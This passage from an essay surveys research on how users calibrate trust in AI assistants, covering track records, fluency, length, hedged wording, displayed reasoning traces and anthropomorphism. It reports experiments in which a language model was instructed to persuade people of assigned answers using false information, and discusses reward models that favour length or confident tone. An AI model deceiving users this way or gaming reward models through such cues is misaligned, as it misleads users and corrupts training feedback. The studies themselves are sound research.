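The table also shows that a user with high expectations loses more trust after an error than they gain after a success. One error lowers the expected accuracy from 0.80 to 0.73, while one success raises it only to 0.82. The drop is larger because an error is more informative to someone who expected a right answer, not because the user is biased against machines. Expected accuracy changes less when the user holds the starting view more firmly. With Beta(80, 20), which also has a mean of 0.80, four known errors would lower it only to 0.77.

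People do adjust in the direction this arithmetic implies, but apparently by less than it implies. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people in the United States use a simulated assistant for three tasks. They fixed its accuracy at 30% for spotting grammatical errors, 60% for planning a day's travel and 90% for answering questions about pictures. In each of ten rounds per task, participants either answered themselves or let the assistant answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the assistant was to be right next time.

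Before each task, participants also said what they would believe if the assistant's next answer turned out to be right or wrong. Biswas and colleagues used these replies to infer how firmly each person held their starting view, which corresponds to a + b in the illustration, and then calculated how far each outcome should have moved that person. On average, participants moved about half as far as calculated (a ratio of 0.52). At that rate, the person in the illustration would drop from 0.80 to about 0.69 after four known errors, instead of to 0.57. The true shortfall may be smaller, because people answer hypothetical questions imprecisely, and the resulting noise in the calculated movement pushes the ratio downward.

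These beliefs affected how often participants let the assistant answer. Those who expected it to be accurate did so more often, and those who were confident in their own ability did so less often, even when they expected the same accuracy from it. Before participants had seen any answers, the accuracy they expected was 8.4 percentage points higher for each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation.

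Confidence in an assistant can change even when there is no correct answer to learn from. Colombatto (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked 200 people to write event plans, a task with no correct answer, and let them request advice from an AI. Those who requested advice became more confident in the AI afterwards, and those who declined became more confident in themselves.

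### Learning with and without the correct answers

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments on how much people learn from an assistant's record, and whether they need to see the correct answers to learn from it.

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. One question asked which is smoother, a billiard ball or the Earth scaled down to the same size. The questions were hard, and a pilot group got only 47% right, slightly worse than guessing. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again.

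Jones and colleagues instructed a language model to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as it could, using false information if necessary. In the first four conversations, which established the assistant's record, a *helpful* assistant argued for the correct answer every time, a *mixed* assistant twice and an *unhelpful* assistant never. Each agreed with the participant's first answer twice and disagreed twice. In the fifth conversation the assistant always disagreed, and the main result is the share of participants who then adopted its answer.

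In Experiment 1, 123 psychology students talked to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and saw the correct answer after every conversation. In the final conversation, the helpful assistant persuaded 95% of students, the mixed assistant 80% and the unhelpful assistant 61%. The difference between the helpful and unhelpful assistants was statistically significant, but the mixed assistant did not differ significantly from either. Over the first four conversations, counting only those in which the assistant disagreed with the student, the helpful assistant's persuasion rate rose from 80% to 95%, while the unhelpful assistant's fell from 56% to 35%.

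Students had therefore learned something from the record, but switching 61% of the time is a lot for an assistant that had just been wrong four times out of four. With only two options, a consistently wrong assistant is as useful as a consistently right one, because the user can always pick the other answer. Part of the explanation is that, for the final conversation, Jones and colleagues picked a question on which the student had been especially unsure, with an average confidence of 21%. They calculated that people this unsure would switch about 40% of the time by chance, so the unhelpful assistant raised switching by roughly 21 percentage points.

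The final advice was also unrelated to the record, since every assistant argued for the correct answer about half the time. When the helpful assistant argued for a false answer, it persuaded 96% of students. Across all conditions, accuracy on the final question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it. A student who learned perfectly from the helpful assistant's record would still have been wrong half the time, because nothing in the record indicated the change. The experiment shows how much influence a good record gives an assistant, but it cannot show whether trusting good records leads to better answers.

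Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students who did not see the correct answers. The helpful assistant persuaded 90% of them in the final conversation, the mixed assistant 88% and the unhelpful assistant 89%. The assistant's record made no detectable difference, which matches the table row where the user learns of none of the errors.

These students did notice some of the errors. In the first four conversations, when the assistant disagreed with them, the helpful one persuaded them 83% of the time and the unhelpful one 53%. Afterwards they rated the helpful assistant as less often wrong, at 3.0 on a seven-point scale against 4.0 for the other two. They had resisted some of the false claims without becoming warier of the assistant that made them. Jones and colleagues suggest that students felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.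 In the illustration's terms, they rejected the answer without adding 1 to *b*.

Experiments 1 and 2 took place at different times, so the students might have differed in other ways. Experiment 3 avoided this problem by randomly assigning 420 students to see the correct answers or not. It also compared live conversation with static hints, in which the assistant named an answer in a single message and gave no reasons. Experiment 3 left out the mixed assistant, and the final question was now the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The assistant always argued against that answer, so every student who switched made a mistake. The table gives the share of students who switched.

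| Form of advice | Correct answers shown after earlier rounds? | After a helpful record | After an unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Live conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| Static hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| Static hint | No | 19% | 16% |

The assistant's record again made a difference only for students who saw the correct answers. Among students who didn't see them, the unhelpful assistant did slightly better in conversation than the helpful one, but the difference could be due to chance.

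Conversation was much more persuasive than hints overall (42% against 17%), but a good record made both more persuasive, by about the same amount on the main measure. This is consistent with people learning how well a source's verdict predicts the right answer, and conversation separately adding persuasive force. However, the record had a larger effect in conversation on the students' confidence ratings, by a barely significant margin, so talking to an assistant may build some trust that a bare hint does not.

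The 67% in the table is a rate of over-reliance, but deferring to the assistant was reasonable given what the students had seen, even though it led to a wrong answer. They had just learned that the assistant had answered all four questions correctly and that they had been confidently wrong on two of them. Across the four experiments, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were incorrect.

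### The user's initial confidence

In all four experiments, the surer participants were of their first answer, the less often the assistant changed it. The unhelpful assistant persuaded 61% of students in Experiment 1 but only 21% in Experiment 3, although both groups had seen its errors. Confidence helps to explain the difference, because students in Experiment 1 had little faith in their first answers, while those in Experiment 3 felt almost certain of theirs.

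Participants' confidence also affected how well they discriminated between true and false claims. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations with AI advisors in which the truth of the assistant's claim did not depend on its record. These were the first conversations in all four experiments and the final ones in all but the third, where the assistant always ended by arguing for a false answer. The researchers estimated that the assistant was only about one percentage point more persuasive when arguing for the truth than for a falsehood among participants who were 50% confident, compared with about 17 points among those who were 90% confident.

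Nearly all of this difference came from people who were initially right. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the estimated chance of talking them out of a correct answer fell from 82% to 60%. For people who were initially wrong, the chance of talking them into the correct answer fell only from 83% to 77%. In Experiment 3, where students saw hints without arguments, correct hints were no more persuasive than incorrect ones, even among confident students. People may need both an argument to examine and enough knowledge of the subject to notice what is wrong with a false claim.

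This is a problem because people usually ask assistants about things they are unsure of. Participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their initial answers. Those who rated themselves more expert in physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly at the start but were no harder to persuade. People who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat more resistant.

The experiments differ from ordinary use. Most assistants are not told to win an argument for a preselected answer, and very few are wrong every time. An assistant that makes honest errors might argue for them less skilfully, or its errors might be harder to catch because most of what surrounds them is true. The model in these studies conceded in 8% of the conversations in which it had to defend a false answer. Participants received no money for correct answers and had only five short conversations in one sitting,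 which is little time to get to know an assistant.

Participants also saw either every correct answer or none. Outside the laboratory, feedback is often late or hard to interpret. A borrower whose loan turns out badly three years later may not know whether to blame the assistant's advice, the lender or a change in interest rates. Experiments 1 and 2 are best read as the two ends of a range, and most real use probably falls between them. Even the students who saw every correct answer learned only that the assistant had been wrong, and were unsure whether it had made mistakes or had deceived them.

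### Algorithm aversion, appreciation and human advisors

Long before chatbots became common, psychologists were asking whether people judge a machine's errors more harshly than a person's. The best-known answer is Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) summarizes their finding that people were especially averse to algorithmic forecasters after seeing them perform, even when they had seen the algorithm outperform a human. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported the opposite tendency, a preference for algorithmic over human judgement, which they called *algorithm appreciation*. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) treats the two findings as ends of a range and says that where people fall depends on the setting.

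Two reviews from 2025 also suggest that neither label describes people in general. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people over two decades and found a slight average aversion to AI, of about a fifth of a standard deviation. They describe this aversion as context-dependent, fast-changing and often an artefact of how researchers study it. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) proposes that people's preference depends on how capable they think AI is compared with humans and whether the task calls for personal treatment. According to MIT Sloan's account of the review, which covered more than 160 studies, people tended to prefer AI when it seemed more capable than humans and the task was impersonal, such as predicting a product's sales. By this reasoning, a borrower might let an assistant add up the interest on a loan but prefer a person's view on whether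 to take the loan.

Both reviews cover many kinds of AI, and much of the older research used algorithms that gave a number or a verdict. Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment instead used advisors that could argue back. They recruited adults online and paired 263 decision-makers with either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-5. The advisors were helpful or mixed, and all decision-makers saw the correct answers. Nobody told them whether their advisor was a human or an AI, though 94% of those talking to the AI recognised it as one.

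Across all conversations, including those in which the advisor agreed with them from the start, participants' final answers matched the AI advisor's 83% of the time and the human advisor's 65% of the time. The AI had an advantage before either advisor had a track record. When the advisor disagreed in the first conversation, the AI persuaded 83% of participants and the humans persuaded 50%.

The results for the final conversation bear directly on algorithm aversion:

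| Advisor | After a helpful record (four right out of four) | After a mixed record (two right out of four) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 90% | 55% |
| Human | 51% | 45% |

The AI's record had a large effect on how persuasive it was, while the human's record had almost none. An AI with two known errors was 35 points less persuasive than one with none, which is consistent with aversion if the term means that people penalize a machine's errors more than a person's. The results don't support the other meaning of aversion, that people would rather follow a human after seeing the machine err, because even with two known errors out of four, the AI was about as persuasive as a human who had been right every time.

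The human advisors, however, were ordinary participants, not experts on the questions, and they had to defend an assigned answer whether or not they believed it. Even when arguing for a correct answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One told their partner that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. A listener who hears an argument like that and then learns that the answer was right has little reason to credit the advisor. Another possible explanation is that people expect a machine to behave more consistently than a person, and so treat its past answers as a better guide to how it will perform later.

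Jones and colleagues also expected trust in a helpful advisor to grow from the first conversation to the last. The AI's persuasion rate rose only from 83% to 90%, which could be chance. The first figure was somewhat inflated because the AI argued for a correct answer more often in the first conversation, and a fairer post hoc comparison showed a rise from 74% to 90%. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these systems starts high and is lost more than it is gained. This is partly a ceiling effect, since someone who follows an assistant 83% of the time from the outset cannot follow it much more often.

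People who rate AI advice highly are not always more influenced by it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants make a donation decision with real money after discussing it with an AI chatbot, with another person or not at all. Participants judged the AI advisors more trustworthy, rational and convincing than the human ones, but also more sycophantic. Their donations did not differ between the three conditions. The contrast with Jones and colleagues may come from the task. An assistant might know the answer to a physics question when the user does not, but knowing more facts does not settle how much of one's own money to give away. The real money may also have made people more careful.

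### From one task to the next

Even a user who knows exactly which of an assistant's past answers were right has to guess how it will do on a new question. With a human expert, this guess is fairly safe, since someone who can solve a hard calculus problem can almost certainly add up a column of fees. Language models are less predictable. A model can succeed at one task and fail at another that looks similar or easier, a pattern researchers call a *jagged frontier*. The phrase comes from a study of management consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023). *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) summarises the study as showing that access to GPT-4 could make the consultants' work worse on tasks outside the frontier.

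Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people use a language model's answer to one question to judge whether it will answer another correctly. Each survey participant estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law and mathematics to logic puzzles.

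For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the assistant's answer to one did not change people's estimate of whether it would get the other right. A correct answer about a television sitcom, for example, did not affect what they expected on arithmetic. When people did generalise, a small language model trained on the survey could predict their judgements with fair accuracy. By that model's estimate, wrong answers changed people's minds more often than correct ones (46% of the time versus 32%). Difficulty also seemed to matter. A correct answer to an easy question did little to raise people's expectations for a hard one, but an error on the easy question lowered them. This is a sensible way to judge people, but it can mislead when applied to a language model.

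Vafa and colleagues give an example of how such reasoning can make a better model more harmful. One model answers all arithmetic questions correctly but no others. Another also answers multivariable calculus questions correctly, but not single-variable calculus, which is normally easier. Suppose a user has ten questions of each of the three kinds. The user sees that the weaker model can only do arithmetic, asks it those ten questions and gets ten right answers. The user sees the stronger model succeed at multivariable calculus, concludes that it can do all mathematics, and asks it all 30 questions, getting 20 right answers and 10 wrong ones.

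Which model served the user better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the ten extra right answers and the ten wrong ones cancel out. If it does more harm than that, the user was better off with the weaker model, even though the stronger one could do everything the weaker one could.

In a simulation with eight real models, Vafa and colleagues found signs that overgeneralising can cancel out a gain in ability. They scored each model by how well its performance matched what people would expect after seeing one of its correct or incorrect answers, and varied the weight given to errors. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 had the best score, at 0.569 out of 1. When errors counted so heavily that a user should rely on a model only if at least 99% sure of its answer, GPT-4 had the worst score, at 0.379, though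 Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored only slightly higher, at 0.392. The expectations were predicted by the model trained on the survey, and nobody actually delegated any work to the models, which are now several generations old. The simulation therefore gives little idea of how often overgeneralising has this effect with current assistants.

*Human Learning about AI Performance* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) proposes that these wrong guesses come from *performance anthropomorphism*, in which people expect an AI to have the same pattern of ability as a human. One of their abstracts, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024), describes a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice. Some of its unhelpful answers resembled what a person might have said and others did not. Users trusted and used the AI less after the less humanlike answers, although these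 were no less informative than the others.

People may also generalise because they form a single impression of the assistant. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's abilities to rise and fall together, even after seeing evidence that they did not. Biswas and colleagues found that when participants moved on to a new task, each additional ten points of accuracy they expected at the end of the old task raised their starting expectation for the new one by three points. The researchers call this irrational because they had set the accuracy of each task separately. But participants could not know that, and success at one task is some evidence that a system is well made, so carrying over a little of the old expectation may have been reasonable.

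Users can misjudge an assistant if they carry over too much from one task to another when its accuracy differs between them. A user who kept a single count across all the tasks in Biswas and colleagues' study would have seen 18 right answers out of 30 and expected 60% accuracy on every task. That figure is correct for travel planning, but it is twice the true rate for grammar and far too low for questions about pictures. The user would therefore over-rely on the assistant for grammar and under-rely on it for pictures, despite having counted its errors accurately. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) makes the general point that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use well if users cannot see where it is weak.

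If people expect AI to fail in human ways, errors on easy tasks should make them less willing to use it than errors on hard ones. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 577 adults in the United States. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. The failures were on the simplest diagrams for some participants and on the most complex for others. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. The bidding rules made it sensible to bid what the chance was worth to them.

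Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. They averaged 23 cents when the errors were on easy diagrams and 25 cents when they were on hard ones, which was not a significant difference. In a questionnaire, participants who had seen errors on easy diagrams lowered their general expectations of AI slightly more, so the type of error may have affected their attitude without measurably changing their bids.

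The bids also suggest that participants responded only weakly to the record. If the tool kept succeeding at the rate they had just seen, a try at the 50-cent reward would be worth 45 cents after one error in ten and 25 cents after five in ten. Bids fell by only six cents, compared with this 20-cent drop in value. Forgetting probably doesn't explain the difference, because participants saw a summary of the results before bidding. But they had to write their own instructions for the tool, so some may have bid low because they doubted their ability to use it.

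Anthis and colleagues suggest that users may not need an assistant to fail in human ways, as long as they can learn where it fails. A calculator is far better than any person at arithmetic and useless at everything else, but people rely on it easily because its limits are obvious. The tool in their experiment also failed in a simple pattern, on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones. Users have no such pattern to learn when an assistant explains one early-repayment penalty correctly and gets the next one wrong after a small change in the contract's wording.

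## Judging answers by fluency, length and confidence

A borrower who cannot check an assistant's explanation of an early-repayment penalty can still judge it by the text. Smooth prose, a long explanation, confident wording and a series of reasoning steps displayed above the answer can each make the answer seem more likely to be right.

How much such a cue is worth depends on how often it accompanies right answers compared with wrong ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the size of the revision:

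odds of being right after the cue = odds before × (share of right answers with the cue / share of wrong answers with the cue)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a bank clerk gives a detailed explanation 80% of the time when right but only 40% of the time when wrong, because people find it hard to give details about something they have misunderstood. A detailed explanation is then twice as likely when the clerk is right, so a borrower who started with even odds should now think the clerk has a two-thirds chance of being right. If an assistant gives a detailed explanation 95% of the time whether it is right or wrong, the detail should not change the borrower's mind. The borrower's likely mistake is to give the assistant's detail the same weight as the clerk's.

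Trust that rests on these cues is still performance-based, because the user is judging the assistant's ability from its output, but the user has not seen whether any of that output was correct. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) contrasts chatbots with a coffee machine. Someone who sets the machine for seven each morning and finds coffee only half the time will soon stop trusting it. Chatbot users tend to judge the text they get by its form instead of checking it against the facts.

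### Users' confidence and the model's

The probabilities a language model assigns to its possible answers often indicate its errors better than its explanations do. Researchers can sometimes read these probabilities, although the chat window doesn't show them. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) compared them with the confidence of 301 people in the United States. Each participant read 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

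Steyvers and colleagues measured discrimination by the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table gives the scores for people who read the models' ordinary explanations.

| Model | Type of question | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of users' confidence |
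|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | Short answer | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Users were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. They also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, their estimates were off by about 29 percentage points on average, and people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better.

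The choice of questions may explain part of the overestimate. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so GPT-3.5 got only 55% right and PaLM2 50%. Participants used to better answers in everyday use would have overestimated the models' accuracy. This cannot explain why participants were poor at telling doubtful answers from reliable ones, since a wide spread of both should make that easier. All three models are also old, and newer ones may produce different explanations.

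A model's answer can also raise people's confidence in themselves more than their accuracy. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,364 people. In one group, accuracy rose from 63% to 69% after participants saw a model's answer, while average confidence rose from 67% to 78%.

### Length and fluency

Readers can take a long explanation as a sign that its writer knows the subject or has thought carefully about it. In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write long explanations, short ones, or only the answer with a stated confidence level. For GPT-3.5, the typical lengths were 115, 34 and 9 words. People were more confident in answers with long explanations than with short ones, and least confident in answers with none. But long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones, with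 an AUC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for none.

Longer answers can even be less accurate. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes earlier research in which assistants answered trivial problems with long, unnecessary calculations. These often introduced errors, and short, direct answers were more accurate. Length is a better guide to completeness than to accuracy, since an answer that lists every fee on a loan has to be longer than one that mentions only two. A borrower may reasonably prefer the longer list, but its length is no reason to think the amounts are correct.

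Fluency is harder to study because researchers seldom vary it on its own. Clumsy or confused prose can suggest that a person doesn't understand the subject, but language models write smoothly on nearly any topic. Blanchard and colleagues note that correct and hallucinated answers can be equally fluent, confident and coherent. If wrong answers are as fluent as right ones, the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1, and fluency is no evidence that an answer is correct. *Trust Me on This* (2026) found that people comparing two answers of unequal quality did not always place their trust in the better one.

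The closest test of fluency, *Graphionale* (2026), compared written reasons with the same kind of reasons drawn as a graph. Among people who enjoy effortful thinking, the graphs reduced over-trust on verbal puzzles, but across the experiment these people also showed a larger rise in under-trust. The graphs may have removed a misleading cue, or these people may have found them less convincing whether or not the answer was right.

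### Confident and hedged wording

Users could learn something useful from an assistant's wording if it reflected the model's internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues tested whether people would notice such wording by having the models write that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", regardless of their actual confidence. Participants' confidence in the answers rose and fell with the wording for all three models. People evidently understand hedges, but the models' ordinary explanations didn't contain hedges that matched the models' confidence.

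The researchers then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence. They used only the trials they had already run in which the wording happened to fit, such as "not sure" on a question where the model's confidence was low. In these trials, users' estimates were closer to the model's true accuracy, and users were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

However, participants' own answers did not improve. On the multiple-choice questions, they also had to choose an answer themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose another, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Knowing that an answer was doubtful didn't help people who had no better one, but it would help more in everyday use, where they could look the answer up.

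Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Rel-A.I.*, had people choose whether to rely on an AI agent in a trivia game. Participants saw a question and the opening of the agent's reply, such as "I'm certain it's...", but not the answer, so they had little else to go by. If they relied on the agent, they gained a point when it was right and lost one when it was wrong. They could also say that they would look up the answer later, for no points. Fifty people took part in each of three experiments.

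In one experiment, each participant played with two agents. One used only confident and moderately confident phrases, and the other used only moderately confident and unsure ones. People relied on the first agent's confident phrases 95% of the time and on the second agent's unsure phrases 10% of the time. Both agents used the same moderately confident phrases, but people relied on them 52% of the time with the confident agent and 57% with the unsure one. (The paper also gives 49% and 54%, the same difference.) For "I'm pretty sure it's...", the difference reached 20%.

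Participants seem to have interpreted each phrase relative to how the agent usually spoke. "I'm pretty sure" suggests less confidence than usual from an agent that is normally certain, and more than usual from one that normally hedges. This is a sensible way to interpret people, because their habits of speech differ. But if both agents were equally accurate when they used the phrase, participants relied too much or too little on at least one of them. Participants still rated the unsure agent less competent overall (2.5 against 3.4 out of 5), and only 40% wanted to work with it again, compared with 74% for the confident one.

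Participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues saw "sure", "somewhat sure" and "not sure" about equally often. An assistant whose wording followed its confidence would use these phrases in other proportions, and users might then interpret them differently. This possibility complicates the remedy that the researchers simulated.

The subject of the question also mattered. People relied on moderately confident phrases 58% to 60% of the time for college mathematics and algebra, but 50% to 53% for law, religion and philosophy. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people still think of computers as good at calculation, although a language model may produce an answer without calculating anything. Or participants may have doubted that they could understand advanced algebra if they looked it up. A friendly greeting also raised reliance, by just under two percentage points on average.

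These choices were hypothetical, and participants knew their score would not affect their pay. The researchers also left out plain statements such as "The answer is...", because *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), an earlier paper from the same group, had found that people rely heavily on models' answers by default. An assistant can therefore seem certain just by not hedging.

Confident wording can also make people less likely to notice errors without changing how much they say they trust the system. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people a picture and a short description of a social situation, with a model's moral verdict and its reasons. Compared with neutral wording, confident wording lowered the odds that a participant would report an error in the reasons by about 39%, but hardly changed agreement with the verdict or stated trust.

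### Displayed reasoning

Many current models generate intermediate text, called a *reasoning trace* or *chain of thought*, before their final answer. This tends to make them more accurate, and companies often display the trace or a summary of it. Lack and colleagues cite research showing that the trace may not be a record of how the model reached its answer, though readers can easily take it for one. A model that reasons before every answer also does so before its wrong ones, so the display can show that the system uses a technique that helps on average, but not that the technique helped with a particular answer.

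*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested the effect on 752 people who played hiring managers. Participants first decided alone whether to hire each candidate, then saw a model's recommendation and decided again. For 20 candidates, both participants and the model had ratings of education and experience. For another 20, participants also had a rating of personality fit, which mattered more than either of the other ratings, and they knew the model didn't have it.

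| Reasoning shown | Final decisions matching the model's, same information | Final decisions matching the model's, extra rating for participants | Gain in accuracy from the extra rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

The reasoning raised agreement with the model by about four points in cases where participants had good grounds to overrule it, even though the reasoning could not have taken account of personality fit. The gain in accuracy may have been smaller partly because participants started out more accurate, since following the model more closely helped a little when they had no extra information.

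Chen and colleagues found that brief and extensive reasoning had about the same effect on people's decisions. This seems to conflict with Steyvers and colleagues' finding that length raises people's confidence, but their participants rated how likely an answer was to be right instead of making decisions. The extensive reasoning also added two more routes to the same recommendation, which may have given readers little new information. The evidence that length raises people's confidence is therefore stronger than the evidence that it changes what they do.

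It is less clear whether reasoning helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that most of them could not solve. The model's answers were wrong half the time, and about 25 people saw each type of display.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
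|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Justification written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces make people accept answers whether they are right or wrong. Their figures don't support this for the full trace, which raised acceptance of right answers by nearly 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Participants who saw it were better at telling right answers from wrong ones than those who saw only the answer. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so the improvement could partly be chance, but the experiment provides no evidence that traces make people more likely to accept answers without helping them judge which are right. Only the justification raised acceptance of wrong answers,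 by about four points, and that difference is small enough to be chance too.

Participants' feeling of having understood the AI was a poor guide to whether its answer was right. In 83% of cases, they said the justification had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, even though a different model had written it afterwards. The figure for the full trace was 57%. When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% of the answers correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% but judged 67% correctly.

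Summaries are also easier to read than raw traces. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), readers rated how easy each was to follow, and raw traces from DeepSeek R1 scored 3.46 while summaries scored 4.54. But *ReTrace* (2025), a very small study of ways to display traces, reports that repeated self-checks and hesitations made some readers more doubtful, so a summary that omits them may remove a reason to check the answer.

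Even careful readers may miss what an explanation leaves out. Park and colleagues planted errors in some explanations and asked participants whether they saw any. About 69% reported an error when the reasons contradicted themselves and 66% when they included invented details, but only 39% when an important step was missing. Since 16% also reported errors in sound explanations, the true detection rate for missing steps was probably lower. These explanations were for moral verdicts, which are harder to check than sums, so the rates may differ for other kinds of answers. But they can also leave out something important, as when a loan comparison omits the penalty for early repayment.

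### When training rewards the cue

Companies commonly adjust assistants by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second program, the *reward model*, to predict which answer people prefer. The developers then adjust the assistant so that its answers score well on the reward model. If the people comparing answers can't check them, they may judge by fluency, length and confidence, as users do, and the training will reward those cues.

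Training can make a cue more common and less informative at the same time. Suppose that before training, an assistant sounds confident in 60% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, a ratio of 2. After training, it sounds confident in 96% of its right answers and 92% of its wrong ones, a ratio of 1.04. Users now see confident answers far more often, but confidence barely helps them distinguish right answers from wrong ones, even if the assistant's accuracy has not changed.

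Steyvers and colleagues suggest that such training may explain why models sound surer than their internal confidence warrants, but they did not test this. Another explanation they offer is that a model generates text likely to follow what it has already written, so after stating an answer it may tend to continue with support for it. If so, models would sound overconfident even without feedback from people.

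The evidence about length is more direct, but mixed. Developers often use language models instead of people to compare answers, and *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested whether these judges prefer length or quality by padding some answers with filler and cutting others short. Three of the four models whose scores it discusses preferred the padded answers, while the fourth, Claude, slightly preferred the originals. All four usually preferred complete answers to truncated ones, so a model can favour longer answers and still judge quality to some extent.

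*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics. One picked the right answer over a wrong one 84% of the time when the right answer was verbose, but only 50% of the time when it was concise. The other four did better when the right answer was concise. One of them picked it 81% of the time when it was concise and 56% when it was verbose. So training on preferences doesn't always favour long answers, but a reward model that favours short ones can also reject the right answer because of its length.

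## Attributing a mind and motives to an assistant

Users judge the assistant as well as its text. A borrower may think the assistant understands loans, feels sorry for people in debt, or wants borrowers to get a good deal. Research on *anthropomorphism*, the tendency to see human characteristics in nonhuman things, often does not distinguish between these attributions of intelligence, feeling and goodwill.

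Intelligence is a reason to expect correct answers, so attributing it to an assistant supports performance-based trust. Goodwill towards the user is benevolence, which belongs to intention-based trust. Attributing feeling to an assistant supports neither kind of trust by itself. Feeling doesn't imply goodwill, since a swindler has feelings but no goodwill towards the victim. Nor does belief in an assistant's goodwill depend on attributing feeling to it, since a borrower can believe that an assistant serves borrowers' interests without believing that it feels anything.

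*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) describes earlier research in which people's ratings of other minds fell into two groups, one for reasoning and planning and one for sensations and emotions. Goodwill is not a separate group, which may be one reason studies of "mind perception" often leave it out.

### Human-like presentation

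Designers can make a machine seem more like a person by giving it a name, a face or a voice. Colombatto and colleagues cite experiments in which people trusted a self-driving car more when it had such features, although they did not affect how well it drove. The results are hard to interpret because a voice might make a car seem cleverer, more sentient or better disposed towards its passengers, and any of these could raise trust. Human-likeness may also affect stated trust more than behaviour, as it did in a study by Kulms and Kopp (2019), where behaviour depended more on how accurate the advice was.

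People can attribute a mind to a chatbot that has no face or voice. In another study that Colombatto and colleagues cite, reading as few as three of ChatGPT's answers increased the mental capacities people attributed to it.

Talking like a companion does not reliably make a chatbot seem more human. In *CompanionSim* (2026), people in the United States rated chatbots' human-likeness and their own trust in them. Companion-like behaviour had no significant effect on perceived human-likeness or on *affective trust*, which rests on an emotional bond, and both estimates were slightly negative. When a chatbot claimed to have a relationship with the user, people liked it less, found it less human-like and trusted it less. Disclaimers about being an AI also lowered trust in its competence. An assistant that is warm or agrees with the user can still seem well disposed without seeming human.

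### What users hear beforehand

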